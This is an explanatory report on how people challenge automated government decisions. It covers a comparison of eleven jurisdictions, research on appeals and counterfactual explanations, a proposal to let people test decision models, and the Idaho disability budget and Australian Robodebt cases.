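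Nominal human checks could also weaken people's rights in New Zealand. If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process, its standard requires substantial human involvement. Under the disclosure statement, the decision then no longer counts as automated. Human involvement is a sensible precaution if officials correct the bias, but if they mostly follow the output, people could be affected by a system with a known bias and lose the right to be told about it. They would still have the ordinary right to a review.

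### One refused bonus in eleven jurisdictions

Ordinary administrative law often helps more than these special rules, because public bodies usually have to act lawfully and fairly whether or not they use software. In *Case 1* (2026), Zußner, Wang and other legal scholars compare how eleven jurisdictions would treat the same hypothetical refusal.

Mrs Ratatouille owns a restaurant and believes she qualifies for a €5,000 bonus for businesses that lost money during the pandemic. She fills in an online form. The platform blocks her application and displays a message that she isn't eligible. It gives no reason and doesn't let her try again. When she asks the responsible office, it tells her that the message amounts to a formal refusal.

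| Jurisdiction | Her main route | What could help or hinder her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | Appeal to an administrative court | The court establishes the facts and decides about the bonus itself |
| China | Reconsideration by a higher agency, or court | She can demand an explanation and object to a fully automated decision |
| Estonia | Court | The authority is responsible for the decision, whatever tool it used |
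| EU institutions | Court of Justice | She had no hearing and no reasons, and no law seems to authorise full automation |
| France | Appeal | The refusal is void if the authority didn't disclose the algorithm |
| Germany | Objection in some states, then court | The authority can supply the missing reasons later |
| Italy | Administrative court | The judge can examine the algorithm's design, data and logic |
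| Netherlands | Objection, then court | A message on a screen can count as a decision |
| Spain | Ordinary administrative appeals | There is no special route for automated decisions |
| UK | Judicial review | The refusal looks unreasonable, and fairness would probably require reasons |
| US | Due process claim | She may struggle to show the kind of injury that lets her sue |

Mrs Ratatouille could challenge the refusal in court in all of these countries, even though an algorithm was involved, but she could win for different reasons. In France, the missing notice about the algorithm would be enough for a court to annul the refusal, even if she didn't qualify for the bonus. A German court would examine whether she qualifies. It would grant the bonus directly if she does and uphold the refusal if she doesn't, despite the lack of reasons.

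She could also lose on a technicality. In Germany, her question to the office wouldn't count as an objection, because she asked for an explanation without making clear that she was contesting the decision. In the United States, she would have to show a concrete injury before a court would consider the merits. One man said a computer error had deprived him of a pandemic stimulus payment, but a federal court dismissed his claim because it didn't accept that the refusal was enough of an injury. That was a tax case, so the ruling may not apply to a business grant.

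In a Dutch case, an applicant for pandemic support in Amsterdam got a message that his housing costs were too low, and he couldn't complete the online form. The authority argued that a screenshot of the message wasn't a decision, which would have left him with nothing to appeal. In 2022 the district court ruled that the message was a decision because it had refused his application and given a reason.

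The national answers on automation are more permissive than Conticelli suggests in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*. Conticelli concludes from them that every jurisdiction treats a fully automatic procedure as unlawful, with similar exceptions. But German law allows full automation where officials have no discretion, and Italy's highest administrative court said in 2019 that authorities should in principle be encouraged to automate how they sort large numbers of applications by fixed rules. Jurisdictions agree more firmly that authorities must give reasons and that courts can review the result.

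Most contributors thought it would make little difference whether the platform used fixed rules or machine learning, which may be too optimistic. Italian courts have worked out how to review rule-based systems but not machine learning, and if a French authority can't explain a model, it can use it only to support a human decision. The contributor on EU law expected that a court could work out which condition a rule-based system had found unmet, and might then order the authority to pay the bonus.

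The bonus is also an easy case, since the platform gave no reasons. Conticelli considers a harder one, in which Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI system recommends refusal, and the local authority follows the recommendation, saying only that a licence would be against the public interest. Because an official signed the refusal, a right limited to solely automated decisions might not help her, but the ordinary duty to give adequate reasons still would.

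The countries differ most over whether Ms Tramp could see the system's source code. Italian courts put transparency ahead of commercial secrecy, and a Chinese court could order disclosure after weighing the public interest against a company's secrets. In the United States, a private developer's interests would generally prevail. The Austrian contributor thought she might not need the code to understand why she had lost. That is probably right for most people, but a lawyer who suspects that programmers miscoded a rule would want to see the code.

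Access can be even weaker when an agency suspects fraud. De Bellis examines a hypothetical tax demand and penalty that an authority justifies only by pointing to its algorithm. Courts in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would annul both for lack of reasons, and a German court could annul the extra tax for lack of evidence. French law normally lets people request the source code behind a decision about them, but it makes an exception for preventing and investigating offences. The taxpayer could therefore see the authority's documents against her but not the code that led to the accusation.

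## How one person challenges a decision, and how many errors that corrects

Legal rights correct an error only when someone uses them. Ruth has to learn that the agency has decided her case, understand why she lost, find evidence, file within a month and persuade a reviewer. If she fails at any step, the nil award stands.

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed 44 people about how decisions are contested in practice. Near Chennai in southern India, they interviewed 20 applicants from Irula communities, an Indigenous group, who were seeking a free land deed called a patta, as well as six officials and two coordinators and a lawyer who help such applicants through a non-governmental organisation. Near Boston in the US, they interviewed six people who had applied for housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four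 housing authority staff. Officials in both places decided without algorithms, so the study can't show how software changes the process, but people disputing automated decisions also have to deal with letters, deadlines and reviewers.

### Learning of the decision and the reason

One applicant near Boston checked on her housing application regularly for about ten years. On one visit she found that the housing authority had taken her off the waiting list, apparently because she had missed a message, and staff told her to reapply. Before the authority refused applicants with a criminal record, it invited them by letter to explain the record. Few replied, and a senior official wondered whether they had received the letters, even though the authority sends them by certified mail, which someone has to sign for.

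People also fail to reply to letters that do arrive. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US tax authority (the IRS), studied 352 cases in which an audit could lead to a ban on claiming a tax credit. In 162 of them the taxpayer never responded, but the post office returned only 16% of these taxpayers' letters as undeliverable (*Taxpayers Can Lose Thousands When the IRS Doesn't Follow Its Own Procedures*). The other 136 or so letters presumably reached an address, though perhaps not the right person. Some people who don't reply are entitled to the money, such as the legitimate taxpayers who didn't get a refund for 2020 because they hadn't answered a letter asking them to verify their identity (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024).

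Sometimes a person has to learn of a decision from someone else. US employers use a federal system called E-Verify to check whether new hires are allowed to work. If the records don't match, the worker depends on the employer for a chance to resolve the problem. Jenks testified at a congressional committee hearing that some employers don't give new hires the legally required opportunity to correct errors.

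A notice can also make the recipient's position worse. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated system called MiDAS to detect unemployment insurance fraud. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that it accused more than 40,000 people over two years with no human involvement. The state demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. According to Gilman, the design of the computer-generated notices led people to admit to fraud inadvertently, so a prompt, honest reply could damage a person's case.

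### Finding evidence

Ruth has payslips, but many people have no comparable evidence because the agency or its contractor holds the records that would show what went wrong. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how defendants can defeat a claim by pointing out that the claimant lacks evidence, when only the defendants have it. For the same reason, Gilman considers hearings essentially useless if nobody can examine the system behind an accusation.

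Near Chennai, applicants sometimes needed evidence that they had applied, because officials might claim that they had never received the application. The NGO's coordinators therefore kept a dated copy of each application and asked officials to sign it at every follow-up meeting. If officials still didn't respond, the coordinators could file a freedom of information request to find out where the application was.

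Officials may also ask for a document that doesn't exist. One woman's husband had disappeared, and she couldn't get the card that entitles widows to benefits because she had no death certificate. Software that required a certificate number would also have refused her, and an explanation would only have told her that she lacked a certificate, which she already knew.

### Filing in time

Applicants near Boston generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority. A worker has eight business days to contest an E-Verify mismatch, often in person, according to testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. The IRS can change a tax return to correct what it classes as a "math error", which can include a missing or incorrect identification number for a child. The taxpayer then has 60 days to respond to keep the right to go to the Tax Court before paying. But Taxpayer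 Advocate Service (2019) found that many of the notices were unclear and that some didn't mention this right or the deadline on the first page. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) still listed improving the notices as an objective.

Filing rules can also exclude people, as South Africa's online-only appeals exclude those who can't get online. Others can file but are afraid to. Residents of one Irula village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Near Boston, case managers and lawyers found that some immigrants saw an appeal as risky or as a sign of ingratitude.

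Announcing a right of appeal may not reassure people much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the UK about using AI to decide benefit claims. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human official raised their trust in the AI only slightly. However, the surveys asked about a hypothetical system, and people can distrust a system and still appeal against its decisions.

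### Persuading the reviewer

A reviewer has to see how the evidence bears on a rule. A lawyer near Boston described tenants at risk of losing their housing assistance who said at the hearing that they were sorry and it wouldn't happen again. The lawyer would instead have shown that a tenant was being treated for anxiety and depression and that a doctor was adjusting the medication. This account may rest on the same facts, but it gives the hearing officer a reason to expect a change and may bring in disability law.

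Even a good case can fail if the reviewer lacks the authority to act on it, as Ruth's would if the reviewer had to treat the payroll record as final. A person can also do everything right and still not get the correction. E-Verify's *Alert* to employers describes a technical fault affecting mismatches referred between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Some workers may have received a final refusal even though they had already gone to a Social Security office to resolve the problem.

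### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. These invented figures show how many of the 1,000 people get through each step:

| Step | Wrongly refused people remaining |
| --- | --- |
| The agency refuses them by mistake | 1,000 |
| They learn that there is a decision to dispute | 800 |
| They understand the reason | 500 |
| They find evidence | 250 |
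| They file in time | 100 |
| They persuade a reviewer | 80 |

Another 90 people appeal although the agency was right to refuse them, and all of them lose. The success rate is therefore 42% (80 of 190 appeals). But appeals correct only 80 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, or 8%.

The general formula is

share of errors corrected = *a* × *s*

where *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *s* is the share of those people who win. Here that is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

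The system's error rate is 10% (1,000 out of 10,000), and neither the 42% nor the 8% measures it. The 42% describes only people who appealed, and they aren't typical. One in ten of the wrongly refused people appealed, compared with one in a hundred of the others. If advisers had persuaded the 90 people with no case not to appeal, the success rate would have been 80%, with the same number of errors. The 8% is the share of errors corrected on appeal, and it would stay the same if the system made twice as many errors and people appealed and won at the same rates.

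The 80 successful appeals are 0.8% of all 10,000 refusals, but an agency that reported this as its error rate would be assuming that everyone who didn't appeal was correctly refused.

Outsiders can't work out the error rate from appeal figures alone. If 2,000 refusals had been wrong and the same 190 people had appealed with the same results, the agency would have published identical statistics. To estimate the rate, it would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody disputed. If it checked 500 and found 50 wrong, its estimate would be 10%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points.

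The formula also helps an agency decide what to improve. Reviewers who never made a mistake would correct 100 errors instead of 80. If all 250 people with evidence filed in time and 80% of them won, appeals would correct 200.

### What published reversal rates count

E-Verify's statistics come unusually close to showing how many errors challenges correct. In fiscal year 2017, employers ran 34.9 million checks and the system returned 383,390 mismatches. According to Forum Together's *Error Rates in E-Verify*, workers successfully contested 52,280 of those mismatches, or 13.6%.

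Jenks reported that employers ran 21.3 million checks in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year, and that the government confirmed 0.19% of the workers after an initial mismatch and found 2.02% not authorised to work. So about 8.6% of mismatches ended in a confirmation (0.19 ÷ 2.21). Jenks also gave a figure of 0.03% for workers who contested a mismatch and lost. If that is a share of all checks, as it appears to be, workers won about 86% of the contests that reached a result (0.19 ÷ 0.22).

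Neither the 8.6% nor the 86% is E-Verify's error rate. Most workers who didn't contest a mismatch may well have had no permission to work, but the group also includes anyone with permission who never heard about the mismatch, missed the eight-day deadline or took another job. Even a small error rate in this group would affect many people. According to MarketBeat, 43.5 million checks in the 2024 fiscal year found about 1.5% of workers not authorised, or roughly 650,000 people. If 1% of those findings were wrong, they would affect 6,500 people.

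US tax figures show how many errors an agency could find without waiting for an appeal. A 2011 study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service examined changes the IRS made to returns because of problems with a dependant's identification number. The IRS later reversed 55% of them, and it could have identified 56% of those reversals from data it already held. Together, these figures imply that the IRS could have avoided about 31% of the changes by checking its own files. The figures are old, and the IRS later cautioned that it couldn't be certain whether a reversal related to a particular math error.

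| System | What the percentage measures | Percentage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-Verify, fiscal year 2017 | Mismatches that workers successfully contested | 13.6% | Forum Together |
| E-Verify, first half of fiscal year 2025 | Mismatches that ended in confirmation | About 8.6% | Calculated from Jenks |
| IRS changes over dependants' numbers, 2011 study | Changes that the IRS later reversed | 55% | Taxpayer Advocate Service |
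| Australia's NDIS, year to June 2025 | Tribunal cases in which the agency's decision changed | 73% | Lyons |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Fraud accusations that an audit found to be wrong | 93% | Gilman |

These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The NDIS figure covers only people who went to a tribunal, and the wider IRS figure also includes taxpayers who never replied. Only the Michigan figure comes from an audit of the decisions themselves. Applied to 40,000 accusations, it implies that about 37,000 were false.

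None of the percentages reflects how long a correction took. Gilman reports that more than a thousand people accused by MiDAS declared bankruptcy and that others lost the chance of a home or job because of damaged credit scores. Statistics on reversals would count a case as a corrected error even if the person won it after going bankrupt.

### Help from intermediaries

Karusala and colleagues found that people succeeded in contesting decisions mainly because someone helped them. One woman from El Salvador, living near Boston, won an appeal after the housing authority refused her priority status. She told the researchers that she still didn't understand why it had refused her, but her case manager did and guided her through the appeal. She said she wouldn't appeal again, because she didn't want to bother anybody.

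Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help accompaniment, a term from community health care for staying with someone until that person considers the task finished. Near Chennai, it included going with applicants to meet officials, because many women felt unable to speak to them alone. The woman with no death certificate got her widow's card after she and others in her position went to the district's highest official as a group and the media took an interest. Near Boston, a case manager noticed that staff were asking a client for information that state rules didn't require. Such checks can prevent a refusal, particularly for immigrants who lack certain documents.

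The case manager still needed an explanation, since she had to understand the refusal before she could argue against it. The applicant's own understanding mattered less.

The study is good evidence of how intermediaries help, but not of how much they help. Near Boston, the researchers started with lawyers and case managers and found many of the other participants through them. Near Chennai, the NGO arranged access to the villages. People who had won alone, or had given up without meeting an adviser, were therefore less likely to take part. To measure the effect, researchers could offer an adviser to a random half of the people an agency refuses and compare how many in each half appeal and win.

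Intermediaries can help only the people they reach. The coordinators near Chennai went from door to door and recorded which documents each family lacked. They came from the same communities as the families, which helped them gain trust. In the United States, the housing authority enclosed details of legal services with its refusals, but Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society's *Contestability on the Margins* reports that many applicants didn't know whom they could call. Most local legal services also focused on people at risk of losing their homes, which left fewer lawyers for rejected applicants. The researchers suggest that an agency could ask each applicant whether an adviser should get in touch, so that people don't have to find one themselves.

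### What a counterfactual explanation can prove

An adviser still needs information about a decision to help someone challenge it. Suppose Ruth has no income and asks for an advance on her benefit. The agency uses a model to estimate the risk that each request is fraudulent, and refuses any request above 0.30. Ruth's request scores 0.34, mainly because the payroll record shows her earnings doubling in April.

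A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. An explanation about Ruth's earnings would lead her to the mistake, but one about how long she has lived at her address could be just as true and give her no hint of it. Huang and Grote therefore consider these explanations an inefficient way to find errors in data.

Counterfactual explanations are better at exposing discrimination. If Ruth learns that the model would have approved an otherwise identical man, she has a serious reason to demand a review. But the agency might have to test many combinations. For example, if Ruth was born abroad, the model might approve her only when both her sex and her birthplace are changed, so changing either alone wouldn't reveal the problem. With *n* characteristics that the agency shouldn't use, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations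 to test, which is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

### A formal definition of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues define more precisely what a person would have to prove. As before, *y* is 1 if a claimant is committing fraud, *x* is her true circumstances and *x̃* is what the record contains. Let *d̂*(*x̃*) be the actual decision, where 1 means refusal. Let *d*(*x*) be the decision the agency would reach if it knew her true circumstances and the true probability of fraud for people in them. The decision is

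- normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y*, meaning that the agency is wrong about her;
- epistemically contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*), meaning that the agency has departed from its own standard of risk.

Ruth isn't committing fraud, so *y* = 0 and the refusal is normatively contestable. If the true risk for someone with her real earnings is 0.22, the refusal is also epistemically contestable, because 0.22 is below 0.30.

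Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation by itself can't establish either of these, even when it clashes with common sense. Suppose the model would approve payment for someone with recorded earnings of 1,590 but refuses Ruth, whose recorded earnings are 1,600. If two such similar people ought to get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be paying the other person rather than refusing Ruth.

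They then set out three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is evidence that an input was incorrect, such as Ruth's payslips. She has to prove that she actually earned 800 and show that the model would have produced a different decision with that figure. To reject this argument, the agency would have to question the model it relied on to refuse her.

The second kind matters when the record is correct. Developers could usually have built many models that fit the data equally well, and these may give different results for the same person. Suppose that 60 out of 100 such models would refuse a claimant and 40 would pay her. Then 40 models are wrong if she should be refused and 60 are wrong if she should be paid, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Her result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of model, but the refusal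 may still have been correct.

The third kind is evidence about something the model leaves out. For example, the model might refuse a claimant because she moved three times in a year, and the council might then confirm by letter that it rehoused her after a fire. The record of her moves and the model's estimate of fraud among people who move often could both be right, but the letter makes fraud much less likely in her case. In theory, considering more evidence never increases an ideal decision-maker's average number of errors. But the agency has no formula for weighing a letter about a fire, so an official has to judge how much it matters.

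A suspicious counterfactual is often enough to trigger a review, and Huang and Grote's account requires only that. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. An adviser could therefore use a counterfactual to get Ruth a hearing, but would then need the payslips to get the decision overturned.

### Letting people test the system

Both papers conclude that people should be able to try a limited number of inputs themselves. Stewart develops this idea in detail, proposing evidentiary rights, meaning rights to obtain and test evidence about a decision before going to court. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test version of the model that decided her case. She could submit up to 50 altered sets of inputs and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings.

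Ruth would enter earnings of 800 and see her risk fall from 0.34 to 0.22. Under Stewart's proposal, a person would have grounds for appeal if a change moved the result across the threshold, if it shifted the result by more than 15 percentile points, or if at least three tests fit a known pattern of discrimination. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, which it could easily do in Ruth's case because earnings are supposed to affect the result. Ruth would learn from the test that the payroll error was decisive, and her payslips prove that it was an error. The organisation would find it much harder to justify the difference if changing only her name moved the score across the threshold.

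Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing and public benefits. In the resolved cases, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who didn't succeeded in one of 11. Detailed explanations from the organisation made no visible difference. Among people with evidence, 94% succeeded whether they had been given a detailed explanation or none, and four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

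These figures probably exaggerate the value of access, as Stewart largely accepts. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that already look strong. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, so some of the difference may be due to better lawyers. One researcher coded all the cases, only 11 of the resolved cases lacked evidence, and the totals vary slightly between tables. A settlement of $50,000 counted as a success, which is very different from winning an ordinary benefits appeal. The cases show that winning without evidence is rare in court, but they don't show how many more people like Ruth would win if they could test the system.

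### Cost, gaming and privacy

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive. An agency would have to train and check many models to show how far they disagree, and pay staff to read whatever evidence people send. They respond that if an agency can't afford to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision. The test queries would probably cost little. Even if all 190 appellants in the earlier example each used all 50 queries, the agency would run only 9,500. Reading letters and payslips would cost far more, but a review can't correct many errors without them.

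Limiting the number of queries saves money but reduces coverage. Fifty queries are enough to test every combination of five characteristics with one alternative each, which takes 31, but not six, which would take 63.

Gaming is a more serious worry for fraud systems, because someone could use the test version to find out which answers avoid a flag. Stewart argues that the limit of 50 queries per person is too low to map a complex model, and would allow access to fraud systems only through licensed representatives. But 200 people who pooled their results would have 10,000 queries, and only a few could reveal a simple rule, such as flagging three changes of address. Restricting access to representatives therefore seems sensible for fraud flags, but much less necessary for a benefit formula that the legislature has already published.

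Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart compares this problem with car makers' cheating in emissions tests, and proposes surprise audits, compulsory logs and penalties.

Comparing one person's treatment with that of others raises a privacy problem. To show that an agency treated her worse than similar claimants, Ruth would need to know something about them, and in a small town she might recognise a neighbour. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer artificial examples to real people's records partly for this reason. Artificial examples can show how a model treats different inputs, but not whether officials override its output more often for some claimants than for others. The agency would have to release figures on overrides by group, leaving out any group small enough for readers to identify someone in it.

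Karusala and colleagues also warn that new tools can give more work to people who already struggle to appeal. Fifty test queries would have been little use to the woman who won her housing appeal without understanding the refusal, unless her case manager could run them. An agency could do more of the work itself by asking for information before it refuses anyone whose result is close to the threshold. It would then have asked Ruth, whose result was 0.34, about her April earnings, and her payslips could have settled the matter without an appeal. She would still have had to receive the question and answer it, and few people near Boston replied to similar letters about their criminal records.

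## Court cases and campaigns against whole systems

Ruth's payslips can restore her 400, but they won't stop the payroll record from doubling other people's earnings. To change that, somebody has to show that her case is one of many and take it to a body with power over the software or the rules behind it. A dispute over a whole system usually goes through these stages, though not always in this order:

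1. People with the same problem find one another. An advice centre that sees 30 clients with duplicated payments in a month knows something that none of them could know alone.
2. Somebody with standing, which means the legal right to bring a case, sues. This may be one claimant suing for everyone in her position (a class action) or, in some countries, an organisation acting in the public interest.
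3. The agency reveals how the system works, often because a judge orders it to.
4. Lawyers find a legal ground, such as a breach of a statute or a constitutional right.
5. The court orders a remedy, or the two sides agree on one. It may be compensation, a change to the system or both.
6. Somebody checks that the agency does what it has to do, and goes back to court if it doesn't.

| Case | What people challenged | Main legal ground | Position in late 2026 |
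| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong* | A formula for disability care budgets | Due process | Replacement formula still unfinished |
| Australia, Robodebt | Debts calculated from average income | No legal basis for the debts | Scheme over, compensation due by 2028 |
| South Africa, Social Relief of Distress grant | Online-only applications, bank and database checks | Constitutional rights to social assistance and equality | Appeal judgment pending |

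### Idaho's secret budget formula

Idaho's health department pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Some of them qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. The department assessed what each of these people could do, and a budget tool used the answers to calculate their annual budget. In January 2012, a group of them sued the department after it cut their budgets.

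The department refused to show them the formula, which it called a trade secret. Their lawyers, from the ACLU of Idaho, won an injunction that stopped the cuts and required the state to make the formula public. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) summarises the main ruling in the case, from March 2016. The judge found that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process, and that the notices telling people about cuts were inadequate. Before confirming a cut, the department would also have to find a suitable representative to help the person challenge it.

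Due process suited the plaintiffs because they only had to show that the state was taking money away by an unreliable method and giving people no fair chance to object. They didn't have to prove what each budget should have been. An accurate assessment doesn't help if the formula is wrong, which is also the problem with the budgets planned for Australia's NDIS. A win on due process gets people a better procedure, but that procedure could still produce low budgets.

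Pi and colleagues write that the plaintiffs turned to due process as a second argument when the trade-secret claim kept them from examining the formula. The court record suggests that the plaintiffs' strategy changed less than this account implies. Poor notices and hearings were among their central complaints, and the ACLU of Idaho says that the state had to reveal the formula early in the case. Disclosure seems to have helped the due process claim, since the plaintiffs would have struggled to show that the tool was unreliable without seeing how it worked.

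The ruling covered everyone who took part in the programme or applied to it, including people who had never complained. The two sides then settled, and the judge approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to build a new budget tool and aimed to finish it within two years. Until then, people could return to their budget from before the disputed tool if it was higher. They could also copy their full assessment records, including the assessor's scoring book, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

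### Why the replacement never arrived

The department missed the two-year goal. In December 2020 the judge set a deadline of June 2022, and it missed that too.

One cause was a second dispute about secrecy. The department had chosen an assessment called the SIS-A after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three options. In 2021 the lawyers asked for the user's manual, which a person might need to show that an assessor had applied the tool wrongly. The department was willing to share it, but the association that publishes the SIS-A refused.

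Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports how the court tried to protect both interests. The two sides were to work with the publisher on a plan for disclosing the manual in cases where a budget cut raised concerns about the assessor's work. If that failed, the department could give people independent assessors who had access to the manual, or find a tool without such restrictions. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

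The judge didn't blame the department for its choice, because nobody had foreseen the problem. But the problem was avoidable. Before an agency picks a tool, while the supplier still wants the contract, the agency can ask whether people will be able to see the manual.

The department was more clearly at fault for another delay. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the department said a condition of that money would have forced it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It decided on its own to wait until the condition expired in March 2024, without looking for money to run both or asking the judge for more time.

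In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt of court, but ordered it only to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The plaintiffs also wanted stronger protection while they waited, such as a rule that the old tool would apply only to people who asked for it. The judge refused because changing the interim system would take staff away from building the new one. He called it a close question whether the department had complied well enough, and wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

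By then the court had appointed a special master, an outsider who helps both sides choose a tool and reports to the judge. The replacement was still incomplete in 2026, according to Pi and colleagues. The plaintiffs' lawyers list the case as won, which is fair for the cuts, since many people have kept their higher budgets for years. People who joined the programme later seem to gain less, because they have no earlier budget to return to.

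Idaho's legislature cut $21.8 million from the pay of disability care providers for the year from July 2026. News From The States reports that some lawmakers used the delay to justify the cut, saying that earlier pay rises were meant partly for the new budget tool, which a court order in the case had prevented.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia's federal government ran the Robodebt scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains how the software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't explain it well enough owed a debt.

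In an invented example, Dan earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, 13,000 in all. He then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that he earns nothing. The software averages his income over all 26 fortnights, which gives 500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by half of any earnings above 100, the software calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 200 for each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. This adds up to a debt of 2,600, although he owes nothing.

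Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but benefits go largely to people who move in and out of work. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady income. The law also required them to use what a person had earned in each fortnight. By making people disprove the debt, the government reversed the burden of proof.

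Dan could clear himself with old payslips if he still had them. Otherwise, the government could take the money from his later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

### Why 220 tribunal rulings didn't stop it

Many people challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then carried out merits review of federal decisions, repeatedly ruled against the method. Terry Carney, a professor of welfare law, told the University of Sydney (2023) that there were 220 such rulings at the tribunal's first level. That is about one ruling for every 2,000 people who received an unlawful debt.

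Each ruling settled one person's debt but didn't oblige the department to treat the next person differently, and the department went on averaging. Hearings at the first level were private. The rulings would have become public if the department had appealed to the second level, but Carney says it never did.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later examined this pattern. According to The Canberra Times, it found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions, and that the lack of appeals shielded the government from bad publicity. Carney goes further and says that the government "gamed" the tribunal. That is an accusation about intent, which is harder to prove than the effect on publicity that the commission found.

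Some officials may not have known about the tribunal's rulings. In 2017 it ruled that the government couldn't legally enforce these debts. The official who ran the department's internal reviews told the commission that she had never read this ruling, The New Daily (2023) reports. Her staff were therefore reviewing other people's debts under a method the tribunal had already rejected.

Warnings from inside government had failed even earlier. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

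### What did stop Robodebt

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. It continued for almost three more years. Then, in November 2019, three things happened within weeks:

- The government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from average income.
- Lawyers filed a class action on behalf of people with Robodebts.
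- The Federal Court made orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about one woman's debt, which treated the decision as legally irrational because no real evidence supported it.

The timing makes it hard to say which of these events ended the scheme. But criticism and tribunal rulings had been building up for years without ending it, so the threat of a public court ruling was probably decisive. Amato's case, like the tribunal cases, concerned a single person, but the government couldn't keep the result private or treat it as an opinion about one file.

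### What the government repaid

The Federal Court puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion (all amounts are in Australian dollars), against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Carney, citing the royal commission, reports 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, and $1.751 billion for the government to repay or write off. The sums are close, but the counts of people differ, probably because they include different kinds of debt.

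In June 2021 the court separately approved a settlement of about $112 million in compensation for people who had paid. A year later the government set up the royal commission, which uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew or didn't care both that they were acting unlawfully and that they would probably cause harm.

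Two members of the class action applied to reopen the 2021 settlement. The government negotiated a new one instead of defending the appeal, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. As a result, no judge has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million:

| Part of the 2026 settlement | Maximum amount |
| --- | --- |
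| Compensation | $475 million |
| Cost of running the payment scheme | $60 million |
| Claimants' legal costs | $13.5 million |

About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A company that helped fund the lawsuit takes $35 million of the compensation. Dividing the rest equally would give each person about $3,500, but actual payments will vary widely. People whose money the government wrongly took can receive a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them.

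People who want more can ask for an individual assessment. The payment can include up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness and an uncapped amount for especially bad treatment. Close relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death and the death caused them a psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected dates as October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed payments, 13 years after the scheme began.

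The usual figure for the total cost, $2.4 billion, combines the two settlements with the $1.751 billion in refunds and cancelled debts. About $1 billion of that is money the government never collected and had no right to. Compensation for harm comes to less than $600 million.

The royal commission also recommended ways to stop departments from ignoring the tribunal, including systems for identifying cases that raise important legal questions and for publishing decisions. Publication would let an adviser with one client find out that 219 other people had won on the same point. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. Carney thinks the reforms have restored adequate routes for individuals but do much less about harm caused by a system's design.

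### South Africa's automated bank checks

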